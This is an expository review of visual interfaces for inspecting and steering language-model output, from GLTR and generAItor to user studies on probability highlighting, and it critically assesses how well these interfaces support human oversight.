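# Interactive interfaces for inspecting and steering text generation systems: linked views, view switching and guided narration in human oversight

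## Text generation, human oversight and four groups of interface patterns

A text generation system is a language model, or an agent built on one, that produces text, code or actions written as text. Most people use these systems through a text box and a column of replies, which show the finished text but very little of how it was produced or what else the model might have written. Over the past decade, researchers in visualisation and human–computer interaction have built richer interfaces. Some colour each word by its probability or draw the alternative continuations as a tree, others merge many outputs into one graph, and recent ones let a developer halt an agent partway through a job and change its instructions. What people gain from these interfaces is much less clear. People may like an interface without understanding the system any better, and even those who do understand it may still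 miss its mistakes.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A simple procedure then picks one token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens, and a low value concentrates it on the most probable ones. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

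Suppose a manager gives a model a memo about a fire drill (Tuesday, 10:00, car park), asks it to tell staff about the drill in one sentence, and requests three outputs:

- Output A: The fire drill is on Tuesday at 10:00; please gather in the car park.
- Output B: Please gather in the car park at 10:00 on Tuesday for the fire drill.
- Output C: The fire drill is on Thursday at 10:00; please gather in the car park.

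Output C is wrong. Suppose that after "The fire drill is on" the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to "Tuesday", 0.11 to "Thursday" and 0.07 to all other tokens combined (the numbers are invented). A random draw at temperature 1 then selects "Thursday" about one time in nine. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce that to less than one time in fifty. Once "Thursday" is in the sentence, every later token depends on it, so a longer message might also ask staff to keep Thursday morning free.

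No step in this procedure checks the sentence against the memo. Because the memo is part of the text so far, it makes "Tuesday" more probable. But a false word can also have a high probability, and a reader then can't detect the error from the probabilities.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Some of the text it produces is a tool call, a request to another program, for instance to search a calendar or send an email. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The record of messages, tool calls and results is the agent trace. An agent with the fire-drill job might look up the drill, write the sentence and email it to two hundred people before anyone has read it. If the email has the wrong day, the calendar may be wrong, or the agent may have chosen the wrong entry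 or copied the day incorrectly, and a reader can't tell which from the email alone.

### Human oversight

Human oversight means a person's ability to understand a system's behaviour, notice when it goes wrong and correct or stop it. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who knows how random draws work may still overlook "Thursday", and someone who spots it may ask for a new version and get one that leaves out the car park. Steering means changing what a system does next by editing, constraining, interrupting or redirecting it. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

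Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these requirements will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing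 names late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The clause on automation bias looks like the weakest part. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A manager who knows about automation bias can still send out the wrong day, and only a test with users can show whether a particular screen makes that less likely.

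### The classification by Wang and colleagues

In *Human-Computer Interaction and Visualization in Natural Language Generation Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) surveyed this kind of interface and sorted the interaction methods into four groups. They collected 246 papers from visualisation, human–computer interaction and language-processing venues, using search terms such as "text generation" and "writing support". Three experts then screened the papers for venue standing, relevance and practical potential, and kept 78, most of them from 2016 to 2024. The criteria did not require interfaces to have been tested with users. The search terms also lean towards writing tools, so the survey is a better guide to interfaces for single texts than to interfaces for agents.

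Wang and colleagues' "exploration and analysis" group covers filtering, zooming and panning, and viewing data along several dimensions at once. The manager hardly needs these features to check three outputs, though filtering for "Thursday" would leave only output C. With three hundred outputs, a filter is the practical way to count those with the wrong day, provided the manager already suspects that the day is a problem.

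Dynamic updates, one of the two dynamic interaction patterns, are displays that change immediately when the user acts or the system produces something new. For example, a small chart next to the outputs might count how many mention each day. When the manager changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in output C, the count for Tuesday rises from two to three and the count for Thursday drops from one to zero. If the interface also has the model rewrite everything after the edited word, the edit steers the system too.

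Linked views are two or more displays of the same material in which selecting an item in one highlights or filters it in the others. Wang and colleagues describe text generation as a search tree with a token at each node, and such a tree could sit to the right of the three sentences. If the manager clicked "Thursday" in output C, the tree would highlight its branch next to the much thicker branch for "Tuesday", showing the exact word at which C diverged from A. The tree would also show how close the choice was, which the manager couldn't tell from the sentences alone.

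In the retrieval and switching group, information on demand is detail that stays hidden until the user hovers, clicks or asks for it. Wang and colleagues call this "information retrieval", a term that usually means search elsewhere in computer science. Hovering over "Thursday" might open a box showing its probability, 0.11, and that of "Tuesday", 0.82. This keeps the screen readable, but it can weaken oversight because a reader who has no doubts about "Thursday" has no reason to hover over it.

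View switching means moving between different representations of the same material. One button might turn the three sentences into a graph in which shared words appear once and the paths fork where the outputs differ. The graph makes the fork between Tuesday and Thursday easy to see, but the tone of each message is easier to judge from the plain sentences. If the screen shows only one view at a time, the user has to remember what was in the other. Linked views avoid this but take up more space.

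Narration and guidance interfaces lead the user through material in a chosen order, with text that explains what to look at and why. The manager might see a panel noting that all three outputs agree on the time and place, then a panel that highlights the day, with an instruction to check it against the memo. The designer or the system decides what deserves attention, which helps a great deal when the decision is good. But a tour of the same outputs that focused on politeness would lead the manager past the error.

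In *Guidance in the human–machine analytics process*, Collins, Andrienko and colleagues (2018) raised a similar concern about guidance in visual analytics, meaning help for an analyst who does not know which tool to use or how to proceed. They wanted guidance to suggest views and actions but never prescribe them, to include reasons, and to let the user opt out. They also warned that it could bias the analyst's decisions. They compared it to car navigation, which reduces the driver's mental load but teaches the driver very little about the area. That is usually acceptable for a driver, but not for someone overseeing a system, who has to notice when it goes wrong.

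Wang and colleagues list 24 representative works in three tables and tag each with the groups it belongs to. Adding up the tags gives this:

| Group | Patterns | Works with the tag, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and analysis | Filtering, zooming and panning, multidimensional exploration | 20 |
| Dynamic interaction | Dynamic updates, linked views | 23 |
| Retrieval and switching | Information on demand, view switching | 19 |
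| Narration and guidance | Guided narration | 8 |

Narration is the rare tag, and the eight systems that have it vary. Four have all four tags, including TransforLearn, an interactive tutorial for beginners on the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The other four combine narration with dynamic interaction only, including VISAR, an assistant that helps writers brainstorm and organise their goals, and TaleBrush, which lets a writer shape a story by drawing a line. Teaching someone how a model works and helping someone write a story seem rather different activities to put under one tag.

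The counts are rough. In their text, Wang and colleagues describe LMDiff, a tool for comparing language models token by token, as having dynamic interaction, but they omit that tag from their table. More importantly, the tables record features and chart types, not what happened when people used the tools. The survey concludes that visualisation improves users' comprehension and trust, and warns that dense displays can overload people who are not experts. Both claims are plausible, but the tables provide no evidence for either. Greater trust is a benefit only when the output deserves it, so a manager who trusts output C more is worse off.

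### Where the patterns came from

These interface patterns predate text generation models. In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) summarized his advice for designers of visual displays as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". He repeated the line once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. By details on demand he meant that once a user has narrowed a collection to a few dozen items, clicking an item should open a window with its details. For filtering, he set the goal that the display respond in under 100 milliseconds, even with tens of thousands of items on the screen, an early form of dynamic updates. He also wanted interfaces to keep a history of users' actions so that they could undo and replay them, and complained that most prototypes did not.

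Shneiderman had in mind collections such as films, maps and medical records, which do not change while someone views them. A language model adds text while the user watches, and an update that requires rerunning the model may take far longer than a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues still list real-time visualisation as an unsolved problem.

Early studies found that coordinated displays worked better than a single one, but nobody knew whether the gain came from the additional information or from the connection between displays. North and Shneiderman (2000), in *Snap-together visualization*, reported an early experiment that separated these two effects. They built a system that let people connect separate displays without programming, and distinguished several kinds of connection. These included "brushing and linking", where selecting an item in one display highlights it in all the others,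 and "overview and detail", where selecting an item in a compact list brings up its full entry elsewhere.

Eighteen students and staff answered nine kinds of question about census figures for 45 US states, with three interfaces:

- a single long report to scroll through
- the same report with a list of state names beside it, unconnected
- the same report and list, connected, so that clicking a name scrolled the report to that state and scrolling the report highlighted the name.

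On questions that people could answer from the list alone, such as how many states begin with M, both versions with a list were faster than the scrolling report alone, and the link made no proven difference. Five other kinds of question required figures from the report and had no shortcut through the list, such as which state has the highest share of college degrees. On these, only the linked version was faster, and North and Shneiderman noticed that people with the unlinked list tended to ignore it. For looking up the sixth state from the bottom, the unlinked list seemed to help a little and the link helped much more. Overall, the linked version was 30 to 80 per cent faster than the scrolling report alone, and it halved the time on the three hardest tasks.

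Participants also rated the linked version nearly twice as high as the others on nine-point scales for ease, speed and overall satisfaction. They rated the unlinked list a point or two above the bare report, although it had not been shown to save them time on most of the tasks.

This is good evidence that links speed up lookup, but it shows little beyond that. The experiment measured the time to a correct answer, so it has no error rate. The participants also knew what they were looking for in a table of settled figures, which is a different task from noticing a wrong weekday in a fluent sentence without being told to check weekdays.

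### What a user study can measure

Opinions are the easiest thing to collect. Many studies use the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with ten statements about a system on five-point scales. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. A high score means that people found the system easy to use, but they may still have missed every error in front of them. Opinions also depend on who is asking. In a separate study of Snap, six people learned to connect displays for themselves and were enthusiastic. North and Shneiderman cautioned that social pressure may have contributed, because the participants knew that the person running the session had developed the system.

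Comprehension questions test what people have understood. For the fire drill, one could ask which day the model produces most often, or what would happen at a lower temperature. But some questions test only whether people can read the display. Anyone looking at the chart of days can answer the first question without understanding anything about the model. A stricter test hides the display, or asks people to predict what the model would produce for a prompt they have not seen.

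To measure error detection, researchers need a set of outputs in which they know which ones are wrong. They also need two numbers, the share of wrong outputs that people flag and the share of correct outputs that people flag (false alarms). Suppose a reviewer sees 20 messages, 5 of which give the wrong day. With a plain interface, she flags 3 of the 5 wrong messages and 3 of the 15 correct ones. With a new interface, she flags 4 of the 5 and 9 of the 15. She catches one more error but judges only 10 of the 20 messages correctly, down from 15, because the new interface has mostly made her more suspicious. That may be worthwhile if a missed error does great harm and a false alarm does little, but readers can't judge this from a study that reports only the errors caught.

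Error localisation also requires the person to identify the exact step at which the error occurs. This matters most for agents, because a person who knows only that something went wrong in a forty-step trace does not know where to intervene. Localisation is also harder to get right by luck, since a random pick among forty steps is correct one time in forty, while a guess about whether a trace contains an error is correct half the time if half the traces contain one.

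Measuring whether a correction succeeds is a separate task and takes the most work. After a person changes something and the system continues, somebody has to check that the result is right and that nothing else has broken. Counts of edits or clicks on a stop button measure how often people used the controls, but not whether the final text was correct, for example whether a message gave the right day.

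Any of these measures can be used in a within-subject or a between-subject study. In a within-subject study, every participant uses every interface, so each person serves as their own comparison. North and Shneiderman used this design to compare three interfaces, and assigned three participants to each of the six possible orders because people learn and tire as they go. In a between-subject study, each participant uses only one interface, and the researchers compare groups, ideally assigned at random. This prevents carry-over from one interface to the next, and keeps participants from comparing the interfaces to guess which one the researchers favor. However, it requires more participants, because people differ a lot from one another. If a person's scores on two interfaces correlate at 0.5, a within-subject study with 18 people estimates the difference about as precisely as a between-subject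 study with 72 in total.

Neither design helps if the comparison is badly chosen. A new interface for a language model often adds several things to plain text at once, such as extra information, a graph, links and a short tutorial. When it does better, the reason may be any of these or the extra time people spent with the material. North and Shneiderman could credit the link because they had also tested the list without it.

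## GLTR: colouring words by their probability

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room) is a web tool that colours each word of a text by how well a language model could have predicted it. In *GLTR* (2019), Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush wanted to help people without technical training judge whether a person or a machine had written a text. The worry at the time was OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Fears of abuse delayed the release of its largest version by nine months (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, *Machine Generated Text*, 2022).

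GLTR assumes that machine-generated text contains fewer unlikely words than human writing. A system that sampled from its full range of predictions would occasionally pick a very odd word and become incoherent, so most systems favour likely words, for instance by using a low temperature or choosing only from the 40 most likely. People use unlikely words even where the next word seems obvious, so a text with very few of them is suspicious.

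### What GLTR measures and displays

GLTR does not need access to the system that may have written the text. It runs the text through a detection model of its own, which in the public version is either a small GPT-2 or BERT, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. With GPT-2, it computes three things for the word $\hat{X}_i$ at each position $i$:

- the word's probability given the words before it, $p_{\text{det}}(\hat{X}_i \mid X_{1:i-1})$
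- the word's rank when all possible words are sorted by probability
- the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_w p_{\text{det}}(w) \log p_{\text{det}}(w)$, which is low when a few words take most of the probability and high when many words share it.

A prediction that gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that gives ten words 0.1 each has 3.32 bits. A high rank doesn't guarantee a high probability, because when hundreds of words would fit, even the top-ranked word may have a probability of only 0.05.

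By default, the colours show rank. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Suppose someone pastes in "The fire drill is on Thursday, so bring marmalade", and the ranks are as follows (they are invented):

| Word | Rank | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | Green |
| fire | 640 | Red |
| drill | 14 | Yellow |
| is | 2 | Green |
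| on | 9 | Green |
| Thursday | 5 | Green |
| so | 12 | Yellow |
| bring | 85 | Yellow |
| marmalade | 4,200 | Purple |

"Marmalade" suggests a human author, though nine words are far too few to judge by. Hovering over the word would open a box showing the model's five most probable words at that point, perhaps including "your" and "a", along with the rank and probability of "marmalade". This information, shown on demand, explains the word's colour.

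The user can also switch to an overlay that divides each word's probability by that of the model's top prediction. If "Thursday" has a probability of 0.05 and the top prediction has 0.20, the ratio is 0.25. Three histograms above the text show how many words fall into each colour band and how the ratios and entropies are distributed. For a long text, the histograms are easier to judge than hundreds of coloured words.

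Gehrmann and colleagues demonstrated GLTR on a GPT-2 story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which had no purple words and very few red ones. A newspaper article and a scientific abstract had many more of both. They also tested the signal without human readers, using 50 articles from each of six sources, three human and three machine-generated. They trained simple classifiers on four sources and tested them on the other two. A classifier that used the four colour bands scored 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, while one that used only the words scored 0.63. Human authors used words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions about 2.4 times as often as the machines.

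GLTR's colours can help show where a text came from, but they don't show whether it is true. In the example, "Thursday" is green even though the memo behind the fire-drill message said Tuesday. GLTR analyses only the finished message, and any weekday is a likely word after "The fire drill is on".

### The study with 35 students

The participants were 35 volunteers from a university class on natural language processing. Each student first saw five texts without the overlay and then five with it, and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. Each set contained two paragraphs from GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, two from the *New York Times*, and one from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for automatic reports on local sport and elections. Between the rounds, the researchers gave a brief tutorial on the colours with one human-written and one generated example. They assigned texts to the rounds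 at random so that the overlay round would not systematically get easier texts.

Students were right 54.2 per cent of the time without the overlay, barely better than chance, and 72.3 per cent with it. The gain of 18.1 percentage points persisted after adjusting for whether students were native speakers and how hard they found the task. Only 42.1 per cent of students said the interface had made them more accurate.

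The paper's abstract describes this as a rise in the detection rate of fake text, but the results section reports accuracy over real and generated texts together. Three of every five texts were generated, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60 per cent. The students could have reached 72.3 per cent by catching 54 per cent of the generated texts and flagging none of the newspaper paragraphs, or by catching every generated text and wrongly flagging 69 per cent of the newspaper paragraphs. The paper gives no false-alarm rate to show which is closer. It does report how often students trusted texts in the round without the overlay, but those figures can't be used to work out the rate because they imply an accuracy of about 47 per cent, not the reported 54.2.

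The order of the rounds is another weakness, because every student used the overlay second, after practice and a tutorial. A group that had the tutorial but no colours in the second round would have separated the overlay's effect from that of practice and the tutorial, much as North and Shneiderman's unlinked list did for linked views.

Gehrmann and colleagues also hoped that GLTR would teach people what to look for. The students noticed some patterns in the generated text, such as GPT-2 repeating the name Pérez where a person would have written "he", and Heliograf using parallel sentence structures. But the study ended with the overlay on, so it could not show whether students had become better at recognising generated text without it.

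### Can people still recognise generated text?

Without help, most people distinguish AI-written from human-written text at close to chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier findings, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations 50 to 52 per cent of the time. For poetry, readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, and rated the generated poems higher for rhythm and beauty. For text from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. If brief training helps so little, the students' tutorial probably does not account for most of their gain with GLTR.

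Accuracy varies widely around these averages. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of how well people recognise AI-generated content, reports accuracies as low as 28 per cent. In one study it covers, people who knew in advance that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people without that warning, which readers outside a laboratory usually don't get.

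Experience seems to help if people can learn from it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that such users are accurate and robust detectors, though the study relied on a handful of expert annotators. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers had to pick the human-written text in a series of pairs. One randomly chosen group learned after every answer whether it was right, while the others got no feedback until the end. Participants started with false ideas about how stiff or readable AI text would be. The group with immediate feedback got better at the task and at judging its own ability. Earlier research reviewed in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) suggests that merely seeing more mixed human and AI content online does not improve detection and may make AI text look more human.

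Nobody seems to have repeated the GLTR study with text from a 2025 or 2026 model, so I would not assume its 72 per cent detection rate applies to such text.

The overlay relies on generated text containing few unlikely words. Gehrmann and colleagues expected that a system could evade it by using more of them, though the text would be somewhat less coherent. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* cites later work in which rewriting generated text to follow more human-like patterns easily fooled automatic detectors.

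### Highlighting as a way to find errors

Newer tools still colour words by probability, but they use the generating model's own probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) presents a tool for auditors that colours tokens in five bands, from dark green for a probability of at least 0.8 to red for one below 0.2, and lists the alternatives on hover. It works with providers that return token probabilities, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a similar tool for close reading, with a button that jumps to tokens with a probability below 70 per cent. A mass of green in GLTR is a reason to suspect that a machine wrote the text, whereas green in *LLM-FACETS* indicates the model's confidence. The paper claims that auditors can see at once when a model is "guessing".

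A low probability can reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a model that produced "At" with a probability of 0.252, when "After" had 0.222 and "Now" 0.173. The low number probably reflects a choice between phrasings rather than uncertainty about the reasoning.

The best result for highlighting comes from a case where the model's errors had low probability. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using GPT-3. One group saw plain answers, another saw measurements in red if their probability was 50 per cent or less, and a third also saw the more probable ones in green. On a task where the model tended to give a wrong cargo volume, 26 per cent of the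 plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent with red only and 58 per cent with both colours. People shown red highlighting were more likely to ask a second question to check the number. The groups' ratings of the tool did not differ significantly, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

But the researchers had arranged for the colours to match the errors. They secretly gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the difficult task. The experiment shows that people can use a good warning, but it does not show how often token probabilities provide one.

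Token probabilities were a poor guide to errors in program code. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three tasks with flawed code from Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that earlier programmers had most often changed. In one task, the code only needed an extra "0" deleted to pass the tests. The probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", while the edit-based highlights marked only the "0".

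With a ten-minute limit, programmers took an average of 9.3 minutes without highlights, 9.6 with probability highlights and 8.6 with edit-based highlights. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant, and the share of tests passed did not differ reliably. The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key because they were based on corrections people had already made to the same code. They show what better highlights might achieve, but a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

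Results with newer models are mixed at best. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer questions, see advice from GPT-4o and answer again. On logic questions where the advice was wrong and differed from their first answer, people kept their own answer 44 per cent of the time without highlights and 62 per cent of the time with low-probability tokens in red and pink, a clear reduction in over-reliance. Those who saw highlights also followed good advice less often (52 per cent of the time instead of 66), although that drop could be chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly. A plain reminder to verify the advice gave a better balance between rejecting wrong advice and following good advice on these questions. Highlighting also lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy and helpfulness.

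Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found the opposite shift in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 participants eight hard medical questions and gave them fixed answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web. Shading uncertain words red raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 65 per cent. The researchers suggest that word-level cues act as local reassurance, which is plausible because a few red words can make the rest of an answer look safe. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, but others called it "visual noise". The questions may have been too hard for checking to help, so easier material could give a different result.

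Better highlights may not be enough either. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied professional translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 translators worked with no highlights or with highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, a separate error-detection model, or changes made by at least two of three earlier translators. None of the highlights made editing consistently faster, not even those based on human corrections. Highlights sped up work into Italian but made little difference for Dutch, and a translator's own speed mattered more than the kind of highlight.

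## generAItor: linked views on the tree of possible continuations

generAItor (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024), a research tool from ETH Zurich and the University of Konstanz, draws several possible continuations of a text as a tree. GLTR lists likely alternatives to a word but doesn't show how the text would have continued with one of them. generAItor is built around beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once. The user can choose a branch, rewrite it and have the model continue from there.

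### How beam search works

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Always taking the likeliest next token doesn't necessarily produce the likeliest text. Suppose a model can begin with A (0.5) or B (0.4). The likeliest tokens after A are C (0.4) and D (0.3), and the likeliest token after B is E (0.9). Taking the likeliest token each time produces A–C, which has a probability of 0.20, while B–E has a probability of 0.36.

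Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts at every step, called the beam width. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and B after the first step, extends each of them and compares the results:

| Text | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B–E | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Kept |
| A–C | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | Kept |
| A–D | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | Dropped |

If the text ends here, the output is B–E. Otherwise the search extends B–E and A–C and again keeps the best two results.

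Unlike the output alone, a tree with probabilities on its branches shows that A was the more likely opening and that E was almost certain to follow B.

### Seq2Seq-Vis and the missing word

Beam search can also drop a good text too early. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a forerunner of generAItor, shows the search tree to people who build translation models. In its main example, the model translates a German sentence meaning that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. The English version left out the dark and ended "when it gets to the streets".

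The tool displays five stages of the translation, and the user in the example checks each one for the error. The model's internal representation of "dunkel" (dark) is close to those of similar uses in the training data. The model also gives "dunkel" a lot of weight when choosing the word after "gets", and "dark" comes just behind "to" in its list of likely words. But the search tree has no branch with "dark", because the beam is too narrow to keep it. When the user clicks "dark", the search has to include it, and the model completes the sentence correctly.

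The click shows that the model can finish the sentence correctly once it has "dark". The search is to blame only if the correct sentence also has a higher total probability than the wrong one, as Strobelt and colleagues say it does. Otherwise a wider beam could still end with the wrong sentence.

Forcing one word can also introduce an error. In a summarisation example, the source sentence reports that the Russian defence minister called for a joint front against terrorism. Changing "for" to "on" in the summary led the model to add "world leaders", which kept the grammar intact but doesn't appear in the source sentence.

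The Seq2Seq-Vis paper reports no user study, but the tool attracted some interest. Two months after its release, it had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub.

### The display in generAItor

Spinner and colleagues designed generAItor for linguists and interested people who are not experts on language models. Its tree of possible continuations runs from left to right, starting with the prompt. The thickness of each line and the number on it show how probable a token is after the one before it. A label marks the end of the most probable branch, and the other branches stop where the search dropped them. Dotted lines mark passages in which the model repeats itself.

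generAItor gives keywords with similar meanings similar colours, which it derives from the model's internal representations, so a change of colour along a branch suggests a change of topic. The lines between tokens are green where the text so far sounds positive and red where it sounds negative. A separate model classifies this sentiment. It was trained on social media posts, so it may be less reliable on other kinds of writing.

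Several linked views surround the tree. A text panel shows the main branch as ordinary prose, with keywords underlined in their colours. A map arranges the keywords by meaning. When the user hovers over a branch, the map shows only that branch's keywords and connects them in the order they appear. Another panel groups keywords by subject, such as politics or biology, and hovering over a group highlights its words in the tree.

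A menu on each token lets the user edit it, delete it and everything after it, or generate new text from that point. The menu can also suggest replacements from a chosen subject area. These come from BERT, so they may include words that the generating model did not produce.

### Following one edit

To demonstrate the tool, Spinner and colleagues describe a journalist writing a short article about the United States with GPT-2 and a sheet of facts. The most probable branch gets stuck repeating "of immigrants", so the journalist picks the second-best one, which continues with "from all over the globe". Later the model writes that the country has "more than 1.5 million people". The correction goes like this:

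1. The journalist opens the menu on the token and enters a population of more than 331 million and a GDP of 25.035 trillion dollars.
2. The tool updates the token in the tree, along with its keywords and colours. The text panel shows the new figures because it follows the main branch.
3. The journalist asks for more text, and the tool sends the model everything from the prompt to the end of the edited branch.
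4. The model adds that America is the largest economy in the world. The new tokens extend the tree, and their keywords join the subject panel.

The edit steered the system, since the new GDP figure probably led the model to write about the economy. But the journalist recognised the error from the fact sheet, not from the tree. The edit also affects only the text after it, so if an earlier sentence also had the wrong population, the journalist would have to find and correct it separately.

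### Comparing prompts that differ in one word

In its comparison mode, generAItor swaps several words in turn into the same place in a prompt and draws a tree for each. It turns off random sampling so that differences between the trees come from the prompts. The user can highlight words from a list, such as occupations, and a chart shows which trees share words from the list.

Spinner and colleagues used this mode to look for gender bias in GPT-2. When GPT-2 completed a prompt about a new graduate's plans, John wanted to become a lawyer and Jessica a nurse. In a completion about someone who did not become a doctor, John was "a man of God" and Jessica was afraid of the consequences of her actions. When the prompt was about why they were afraid of becoming doctors, Mr Smith feared being accused of paedophilia and Mrs Smith feared being accused of witchcraft.

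Bias tests often use a fixed sentence with a gap and count which words the model puts there. The trees showed two problems with this method. When the prompt called someone great and continued with "However", the model often wrote that the person was not a player or not a jerk. Counting the word "player" would not distinguish "is a player" from "is not a player". The words being tested also appeared at different positions, so a test that checked only one position would miss some of them.

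These examples are useful for suggesting what to test, which is how Spinner and colleagues describe their use. They are weak evidence of how biased GPT-2 is, because they rely on a few names and prompts. Comparing only the most probable outputs can also exaggerate a small difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lawyer" has a probability of 0.21 and "nurse" 0.20 after John, and the reverse after Jessica. The outputs alone would suggest a strong stereotype, but the trees would show that the two words are nearly tied after each name.

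In *Revealing the Unwritten*, Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues (2023) used the same tool to study how RedPajama, an open model, responds to prompts. When asked which red berries grow on small green bushes, the model did not have "raspberries" among its top three answers. When told not to use the word, it ranked "raspberries" first. In another test, adding one space to the end of a question about India's GDP made the model produce blank lines instead of an answer, probably because it had learned to treat a space and the following dollar sign as a single token.

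*Revealing the Unwritten* also measured how much relevant material beam search drops. The researchers gave two prompts to each of two small models, BLOOM and RedPajama, and counted the words in each resulting tree that came from a list related to the prompt, such as names of countries. In the tree with the most matches, the main branch contained 27 listed words, the branches ranked just below it contained 41, the next group 30, and the remaining two groups 5 between them. The researchers concluded that a beam width above 4 is rarely worthwhile.

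In that tree, after adjustment for depth, the listed words in the two closest groups were about as probable on average as those in the main branch. The search probably dropped those branches because of unlikely words later on. The counts are somewhat inflated for the runners-up, because there can be many of them and only one main branch, so together they contain more text. A country's name also counts as a match even if the statement about that country is false.

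### The two user studies

Six people who were not experts on language models tried the text-writing mode with GPT-2. After an introduction, each spent 15 to 25 minutes working on the article about the United States with a researcher, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. All six found the tool easy to use. The tree helped them spot and discard repetitive text quickly, and the alternatives gave them ideas. They disliked the amount of manual work, and some wanted each node to hold a whole sentence instead of a token. One described the model as "working against him" while he tried to steer it.

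In the other study, four computational linguists used the comparison mode. They spent 10 to 20 minutes on each of two open tasks, examining how one RedPajama model handled negation and looking for bias in another. All four could work independently after a minute or two. Three used the comparison between prompts heavily. Two rarely used the word lists and the chart of shared words, and the other two ignored them. Two participants explored eagerly, and two needed more guidance.

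One linguist rightly objected that when many tokens have similar, low probabilities, a tree showing only the top few is misleading because it leaves out others that were almost as likely. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.04, 0.039 and 0.038, for example, together they account for less than 12 per cent of the total probability.

The paper says the two studies prove the tool's usability, but I would only call the results encouraging, because there were ten participants and no other interface for comparison. Neither study counted the errors participants found or missed, or checked whether their edits improved the text. Participants also worked beside a researcher, which may have made their ratings kinder. The non-expert study didn't include the sentiment colours, because Spinner and colleagues added them after a participant asked for something similar.

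### Adapting the model to the user's edits

Editing a branch changes one text, but generAItor can also train the model on the edited branch, which can affect later texts. The user can save a copy of the model first and return to it if training makes the output worse.

Spinner and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 without users. They trained the model on a single sentence for one or two steps and measured the probability of its last word:

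| Sentence | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| After you've watched this movie you'll be **deaf** | 0.001% | 0.018% | 1.0% |
| Behind the trees had hidden a giant **gn**ome | 0.12% | 0.26% | 0.97% |
| The american bullfrog is the largest **animal** | 4.6% | 26% | 83% |

For "gnome", the figures are for the first token, "gn". The paper's text gives a lower figure for "deaf" after two steps, 0.08 per cent, and reports 32 per cent after four. Either way, a few steps had a large effect. After two steps, the model would usually complete the bullfrog sentence with its false ending. Training on an edit makes the model more likely to reproduce it, whether or not it is correct.

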